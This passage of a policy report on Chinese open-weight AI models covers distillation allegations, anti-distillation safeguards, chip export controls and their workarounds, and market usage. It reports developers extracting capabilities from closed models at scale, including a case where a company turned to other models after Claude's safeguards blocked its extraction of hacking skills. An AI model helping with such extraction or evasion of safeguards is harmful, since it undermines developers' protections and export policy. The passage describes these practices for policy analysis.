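China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, SC Media reported in April. DeepSeek had responded to the earlier charge about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on the model. The company said it had trained its base model on ordinary web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models, but had not deliberately trained it on OpenAI's output. This response does not address the 2026 allegations about Claude.

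Independent researchers have compared the words that different models overuse, and Ho notes that the pattern in DeepSeek's models seemed to shift from resembling OpenAI's to resembling Gemini's. He questions how much weight this deserves, partly because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output.

### How closed developers defend their models

Closed developers try to recognize distillation from patterns of use, such as thousands of accounts asking for the same narrow skill, because a single question looks ordinary. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such traffic, links suspicious accounts to the organization behind them, and can require users to prove their identity. It also shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies.

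Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. A newer safeguard, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, stops customers from changing earlier parts of a conversation that the model's reasoning depends on. It applies to new accounts on several recent models and to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October that its measures had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. The company also acknowledged lost revenue and some disruption for honest customers. Anthropic has not eliminated distillation, because paying customers must still see answers, and a student model can learn from those.

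Protecting one model can also lead copiers to switch to another. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to learn hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model. Withholding a model from the general public is more effective. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which are restricted in this way, but a company that withheld every model would have little to sell.

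### Does copying explain the small gap?

Anthropic argued in February that the rapid progress of the Chinese developers depended "in significant part" on American models. In November, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators, working with the House Select Committee on China, similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rested on extracted capabilities. Evidence that developers copied answers can't establish either claim without also knowing how far behind their models would have been otherwise.

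The amount of data is large enough to matter. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's earlier 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion.

These totals overstate the amount of new training material, because long conversations repeat earlier text and developers use many exchanges for routine work. Z.ai, for example, used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Lambert also warns that answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, so a developer needs to do its own research to use them well.

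The amount of alleged copying does not match the ranking of the models. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot has the strongest open-weight model. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had barely used Claude by February, and Lambert expected a negligible effect on its next model. That model, V4 Pro, lagged further behind than its Chinese rivals did on one index but not on another. The comparison is weak because DeepSeek may have learned from other American models, but it gives little support to the idea that access to Claude determines which developers do well.

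The longer lag that Epoch AI found in hacking fits the copying explanation somewhat better, because closed developers guard hacking skills more closely than most other skills. But open developers may also train less for hacking, or remove the skill on purpose, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho considers distillation the most promising way for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to keep up, but he doubts that it can close the whole gap. If it had the same effect as tripling that developer's compute, a gap of a little over three times would remain.

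That threefold saving in compute equals roughly 13 months of progress if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. It equals about three to five months at the 16- to 60-fold yearly improvement that MIRI found for models matching existing scores. MIRI's figures suit the question better, although they already include gains from copying. Without distillation, open models might therefore be several months further behind, which is a large difference when the lag is only about six months.

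Lambert puts less weight on copying. In February he did not consider it crucial to the Chinese developers' post-training, and in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) he predicted that regulating copying would not decide the balance between open and closed models. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he pointed instead to training environments. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new ones, and followers buy them later at a steep discount.

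He made that judgment in February, before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns, so it may be too low. But even those reports don't show how the exchanges affected any model's scores. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how important distillation was to any particular developer. Copying probably shortens the lag without accounting for all of Chinese developers' progress.

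A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with a closed model's answers and one without, and then give both the same further reinforcement learning. Chinese developers could do this, but they have no reason to publish the result. American developers could do it with an open base model and their own models as teachers.

### Why a follower needs a leader

A developer that trains on a closed model's answers has to wait for a better closed model to come out, then collect its answers, train on them and release the result. Collecting can begin almost at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Training takes longer, and Ho uses three months as an example.

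Distillation therefore explains a lag of a few months better than it would explain an open model taking the lead. It also explains very short lags less well. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's score, and its service opened 52 days after Fable 5.1's release. Moonshot would have had less than two months to collect Fable 5.1's answers and train on them, so it probably relied mostly on its own work and on answers from older models.

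A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. If the teacher solves a problem only once in ten tries, a developer can check the answers, keep the correct one, and use it to train a student that succeeds more often. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus line, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. A developer that learns from a leading model's answers could therefore overtake the leader, but it would need more than copying to stay ahead.

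Representative Pat Harrigan fears that China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind the United States, at 5 to 10 percent of the cost, and will invest heavily once the American market weakens (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). He offered no evidence of such a plan, and developers short of chips would have reason to copy closed models even without one. But the money saved by copying could pay for original research later.

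### Where U.S. measures stand

In April 2026 the White House science office promised in a memo to share information with American companies, develop defenses with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memo imposed no penalties.

The main bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign developers that extract capabilities from closed American models, along with the companies that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names, consider adding them to the Entity List of restricted companies, and be allowed to freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to the bill tracker The Lobby, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation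 Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

The bill has critics even among people who want action. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) called for changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. Industry groups worry about what it would cost cloud providers to screen their customers. Penalties on named companies might also fail to stop much of the spread, because once a developer publishes a distilled model's weights, others can learn from that model instead.

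In October, Harrigan and Representative George Whitesides proposed the milder AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by developers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

Companies also want to know what information about attackers they may share with each other. Just Security reported that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting this sharing, and called for official guidance followed by legal protection for it.

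By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. In their November 20 report, the House committees recommended penalizing illicit extraction. As of early December, the federal response still consists mainly of warnings and voluntary cooperation, and closed developers do most of the enforcement.

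## Computing power and the record of chip controls

Step 2 of the argument holds only if developers beyond the reach of U.S. law can get enough training compute. Published methods and a rival model's answers let them train with less, but they still need chips. The best training chips are American designs, mostly Nvidia's, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

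### Why open methods do not replace chips

The compute for a training run, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to predict each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token and trained on about 30.5 trillion tokens, including those used to train the earlier K2. The formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K2.5's design is public, but anyone repeating the run would need the same number of operations as Moonshot.

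Developers also need compute for experiments before the final training run, because they have to test even published methods on their own data and at their own scale. A company with ten times as many chips can try ten times as many ideas, or test the same ideas at a size closer to that of the final run.

Serving customers also takes compute, and chips used for this cannot train the next model at the same time. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, so each token it reads or writes takes about 2 × 104 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute in 28 days as the whole training of K2.5.

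### GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its capability scores. The table gives its May 2026 figures for four models, with each score's uncertainty range in brackets.

| Model | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, closed) | July 9, 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) |
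| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 5, 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | August 7, 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | January 27, 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |

On these figures, Moonshot's K2.5 came within 1.8 points of GPT-5 after 173 days, with about an eleventh of the compute. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so K2.5 may be as good as GPT-5 or slightly better.

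The compute figures are less certain. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size or how much data it was trained on, so Epoch had to guess both. If the GPT-5 figure were three times too high and the K2.5 figure three times too low, the ratio between them would fall from 11 to about 1.3.

Some of the saving comes from being later. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a 173-day delay accounts for a factor of 1.6 and leaves a factor of about seven. At MIRI's faster rates for matching an existing score, the same delay accounts for a factor of four to seven and leaves only 1.6 to 3. But MIRI's rates already include every way of saving compute, so they don't explain this saving.

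The comparison shows that a developer can follow the leaders with much less compute, but it doesn't show that a developer can take the lead that way. By the time K2.5 came out, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 154.2, six points higher than K2.5. Compute alone also doesn't determine the score, since Grok 4 apparently used 86 times as much as K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch's table has no compute figures for GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6, so the same calculation isn't possible for the leading models of spring 2026.

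### What it costs to run an open model

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each and 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) concludes that a single machine with a consumer graphics card practically cannot run even the smaller version.

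Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1,410 gigabytes, just enough to hold the four-bit weights. All the weights must be in memory, including those of idle experts, because any later token may need them.

Ten chips would leave almost no memory for the data the model stores about each conversation. The file may also be larger than calculated, since the download of Kimi K3, from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, was 1.56 terabytes. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers, with 16 chips and about 2,260 gigabytes of memory.

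Few companies need to buy those servers, because they can pay a hosting company that runs the model for many customers. Suppose 16 chips rent for $3 an hour each, or $1,152 a day in total. A firm that rents them for itself and uses a million tokens a day pays $1,152 per million tokens. A host that keeps the same chips busy at 5,000 tokens a second produces 432 million tokens a day, for $2.67 per million. Sharing is cheaper because the chips must read the model's weights from memory at every step, and one reading can serve many customers' requests at once.

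Hosting also limits how much chip controls can slow the spread of Chinese models. An American or Malaysian cloud company can run K3.1 Pro for its customers on chips that Moonshot is not allowed to buy. The controls affect how fast Moonshot can train its next model and how many users it can serve directly, but not how many people elsewhere use the current one.

### From the H100 ban to H200 licenses

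The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes U.S. export rules, measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sale to China |
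|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Blocked since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal from 2023, stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Blocked |

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 for AI work but had slower connections to other chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the limit on data exchange and set the main limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. In a later notice, BIS described the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.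 Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

BIS next turned to the parts that Chinese chipmakers need. A December 2024 rule added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips. Analysts had recently found a component from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not supposed to supply Huawei.

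The Biden administration's last major rule, also from January 2025, would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains the rule's three tiers of countries, from close allies with almost unrestricted access to countries with none. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China and began to consider licenses for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20. China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and others that month, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. But a later Reuters report, cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, said about ten Chinese companies had U.S. permission to buy H200s and none had received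 any, because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases to support domestic chipmakers. The Chinese government's policy therefore caused at least part of the country's chip shortage in 2026.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Restricted chips have reached China despite U.S. export controls. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and a million chips.

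Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which the researchers consider possible only if many of them contained AI chips.

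The prices are good evidence that expensive AI servers took this route, but they don't show which chips were inside. The 1.5-gigawatt total relies on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check it. If it is even roughly right, a very large number of chips have gotten past the controls.

Renting chips abroad was simpler, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through an Indonesian data center. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use 36,000 B200s in about 500 systems in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

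It is less clear whether Chinese firms could legally buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sales to any company with a Chinese parent need a license, wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Blackwell chips this way, although Trump officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed.

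Chinese companies can also use domestic chips, mainly Huawei's. Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable system, and uses about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so it is limited more by how many chips it can produce, and the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment are meant to keep that number low. ByteDance has been moving toward Chinese chips, but eWeek attributes this to policy and does not take it as proof that the chips have caught up with Nvidia's.

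### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, a new BIS rule closed much of the rental route. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in government documents.

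BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly keeps that position and regulates the chips instead. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The rule therefore applies to computing power for a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. It also covers access through an intermediary, as 박 (2026) points out in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

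"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would have about 108 times the limit, and INF Tech's Indonesian cluster about seven times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several that are linked to work as one. It also applies when a data center bought its chips for permitted customers and later switches to serving Chinese customers.

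Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The main penalty therefore seems to be losing access to new chips.

The rule separately requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

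Several routes remain open:

- **Small clusters.** Chips just below the limit can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. If training used 40 percent of that, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take seven months and one the size of GPT-5's would take seven years. A Chinese company could also rent below the limit in several unlinked data centers, which is of little use for one big training run but enough for experiments and for serving customers.
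- **Recommendation systems.** The rule exempts the commercial systems that choose videos or products for users. ByteDance runs some of the largest, and the same chips can train a language model, so somebody has to check what the chips are doing.
- **Data centers in the United States.** Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers on American soil and use them from abroad.
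- **Licenses.** BIS will decide applications case by case, so the administration can be strict or generous without changing the rule.

The rule's legal basis is also open to argument. Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the status of earlier rental deals contestable. Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but in early December Nanos and colleagues still listed it among legislation to come.

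Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers. Nvidia itself had earlier allowed cloud companies to use up to half of their chips for Chinese customers. Thousands of B300s, Nvidia's newer model, went up for resale, and their rental price fell by about 7 percent in a month. SemiAnalysis puts delayed or canceled cloud business at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures.

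### Have the controls worked?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) reports Chinese executives saying the restrictions are stifling the country's AI development. Executives have reasons to say this, since it excuses weak results and may help get the rules changed. The companies' spending is more convincing, because they would not smuggle chips or set up a 36,000-chip cluster in Malaysia if they could easily get equivalent hardware at home.

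The case against the chip controls is that Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came within months of the best closed models, and that Kimi K2.5 was developed on a small budget. The controls have failed if they were meant to keep Chinese models years behind.

These successes are weaker evidence about the controls than they seem, because the controls were never complete. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Later models may have used smuggled or rented chips, but developers seldom say how they got their chips. A good Chinese model could therefore mean that computing power matters less than U.S. officials assumed, or that the developer had more of it than the controls were meant to allow.

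The remaining lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls either, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy any chip since 2022. Chinese developers have less money than the American leaders, so they would probably be somewhat behind even without controls. Distillation and the more efficient use of chips that a shortage encourages narrow the lag and hide part of the damage the controls do.

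Followers that face no chip controls provide an indirect test. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, yet its model Ergo was almost three times as far behind at release as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral can also buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its Mistral Large 4 scored less than half as much as K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. Freedom to buy chips is therefore not enough to produce a leading model. But Moonshot may be better at training models than Amazon or Mistral, so the comparison doesn't rule out that more chips would help it.

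Another approach is to estimate how much compute the controls take away and convert that loss into time, as with distillation. A threefold loss would again come to about three to five months at MIRI's rates, but the factor of three is an assumption. Measuring the actual loss would require knowing how many chips each developer has and how many more it would have bought without the controls.

The evidence suggests that the controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China and have probably added to the lag, though by an unknown amount. The November rule may allow a better estimate because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. If developers that relied on chips rented abroad fall further behind during 2027 while those that train in China do not, the loss of compute would be the likely cause. The comparison would be less clear if Beijing responded by letting its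 companies take delivery of H200s.

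## Who uses open models: traffic, prices, markets and armed forces

How much control the United States loses when Chinese developers publish their models' weights depends on how many people use the models, what they use them for, and whose machines they run them on.

The U.S. government has already used a closed provider's power to cut off users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. Four days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, on which no order could have had the same effect. A government could order American hosting companies to stop serving the model, but their customers could move to a foreign host or run the weights themselves.

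### The OpenRouter study of 100 trillion tokens

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records show which model handled each request and how many tokens went in and out, but not the text. The paper counted a model as Chinese if its developer was in China, Hong Kong or Taiwan.

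Over the year, closed models from outside China handled 70 percent of the tokens in an average week, open models from outside China 13.7 percent, and Chinese open models 13 percent. The share of Chinese open models grew fastest, from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. By the end of the period, open models together had about a third of the traffic. Use of open models jumped when a strong new one came out and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests that developers were building products on them and not just trying them out.

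Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and its investor, the venture capital firm a16z, call OpenRouter's marketplace a representative view of usage. It is probably too small and too unusual to be representative. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, a rate of about 23 trillion a month. Google said in October that its own products processed 1.3 quadrillion a month, more than 50 times as many. Developers also choose a marketplace to compare models and switch between them, so they are more likely than other customers to try a cheap new model.

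OpenRouter's data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic, which understates the use of closed models. They also leave out everyone who runs downloaded weights on private machines, which understates the use of open ones. This second group matters more for control because its members don't depend on a host that could refuse their requests, as OpenRouter users do.

There is much less evidence about private use. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. Many people have therefore modified Qwen, but nobody knows how many of their versions are in regular use.

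### Usage in 2026

Aubakirova and colleagues thought the open share had settled at roughly 30 percent, but it more than doubled within a year, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Three other reports cover different groups of users. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, covers a service similar to OpenRouter from the web-hosting company Vercel. Quartz (2026) gives separate figures for U.S. companies on OpenRouter. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, uses spending data from Ramp, which handles expenses for American firms.

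| What the figure measures | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | Week of December 1, 2025 | 31% |
| Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | Week of November 23, 2026 | 78% |
| Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter | Late 2026 | Just over 25% |
| Open models' share of tokens on Vercel | August 2026 | 56% |
| Chinese models' share of U.S. companies' tokens on OpenRouter | First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
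| Chinese models' share of U.S. companies' tokens on OpenRouter | Weekly, February to early July 2026 | Over 30%, with a peak of 46% |
| AI-buying firms that pay for a platform serving open and Chinese models | July 2026 | 6.1% |

Open models accounted for 78 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter but only about 26 percent of the spending. The average token from a closed model therefore cost about ten times as much as one from an open model: (74 / 22) / (26 / 78) ≈ 10.

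Token counts also exaggerate how much work open models do, because an agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79 percent of all tokens but made only 21 percent of the requests.

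Most open-model traffic goes to cheap models rather than the ones closest to the frontier. In the week to December 7, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, with 77.8 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, had 5 trillion, about half as many as Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon's Ergo had 2.5 trillion in its first week.

Chinese developers dominate the open part of the market. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are in China, and they account for 83 percent of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that by late November, Chinese models had led the marketplace in weekly usage for 30 weeks in a row.

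American companies' closed models lost share on OpenRouter even as their use grew. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent of the platform's tokens in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. Over the same period, the number of tokens these models handled rose almost fortyfold.

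Some American firms are turning to Chinese models to cut costs. The startup Lindy, which had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4 because it was ten times cheaper, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Fortune (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was also turning to Chinese models.

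Other firms adapt open models to their own work. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a job it had previously used Claude for. The legal software company Harvey trained Kimi K3 further on legal work and said the result beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. If Harvey is right, specialized training can move an open model from behind the frontier to ahead of it in a single field.

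Such cases are still a small part of the American market. In July, 43.5 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.7 percent paid OpenAI, and both shares were rising. Ramp's chief economist found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. But his 6.1 percent figure may be too low, because a firm can also use open models through a general cloud provider or on its own servers.

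### What buyers get for their money

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) identifies which models offer the best performance at each price. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. This is fairer than comparing prices per token, because some models use far more tokens than others to reach the same answer.

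They then looked for the models that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, open models made up much of this group at low and moderate prices, while the most accurate models were mostly closed and cost more. A customer with a fixed budget would therefore often have chosen an open model, and one who needed the most accurate answers would usually have chosen a closed one.

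The price of reaching a given score on the science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a buyer who can wait six months pays a third to a half as much for the same performance. But the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and generated longer reasoning.

Any company with enough chips can host an open model, so competition tends to keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Only the developer of a closed model and its partners can sell access to it. Gundlach and colleagues had too few open models to make the same comparison for software engineering, where a wrong answer may have worse consequences than on an exam.

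A speaker for Brookings estimated that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. Whether that is a good deal depends on the cost of failure. Suppose a closed model charges $1 per task and fails 5 percent of the time, while an open model charges 10 cents and fails 10 percent of the time. If repairing a failure costs F dollars, the expected cost per task is:

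- closed model: 1 + 0.05F
- open model: 0.10 + 0.10F

The open and closed models are equally good choices when F = $18. The open model is better for sorting customer emails, where a mistake costs a few cents, and the closed model is better for changing a bank's payment software.

Inexpensive models can handle many corporate tasks. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one investor said that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests. Customers of closed companies also economize. According to Ramp, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, even though many considered it the best model on the market.

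Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and concluded that either kind was adequate for tasks under eight hours. That conclusion overstates what both kinds can do reliably, because it is based on the length of task a model completes half the time. Mozilla also campaigns for open technology.

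The strongest open models are not especially cheap. The following figures from Taboga show the cost of running each model on the whole Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026, and its output speed.

| Model | Access | Cost of running the index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 | 69 |
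| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 cost 29 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol but generated text at half the speed. xAI's closed Grok 4.5 was cheaper than either open model. CAISI's results on the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro were also mixed. A buyer who only wants to save money should therefore compare specific models rather than assume that an open one will be cheaper.

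Companies have reasons besides price to choose an open model. They can train it on confidential data without sending the data to a competitor. Washington also makes open models more attractive when it uses its power over closed ones. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June gave foreign customers a good reason to want a model that no one can withdraw.

### What financial markets made of open models

Investors bet on how AI will affect companies and the economy, so market prices might show whether they expect open models to erode the American lead. Two studies looked at how prices moved around model releases.

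Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, mainly studied yields on U.S. government bonds, the annual return investors demand for lending. In theory, long-term yields should rise if people expect AI to bring either great wealth or catastrophe, because both make saving for the distant future less worthwhile. But an earlier study found that yields fell around the release of leading models, nearly all of them closed.

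Björkegren added open models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. He examined a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. He estimated the average change in yields on each day of the window, allowing for the general trend and overlapping windows, and added up the daily changes.

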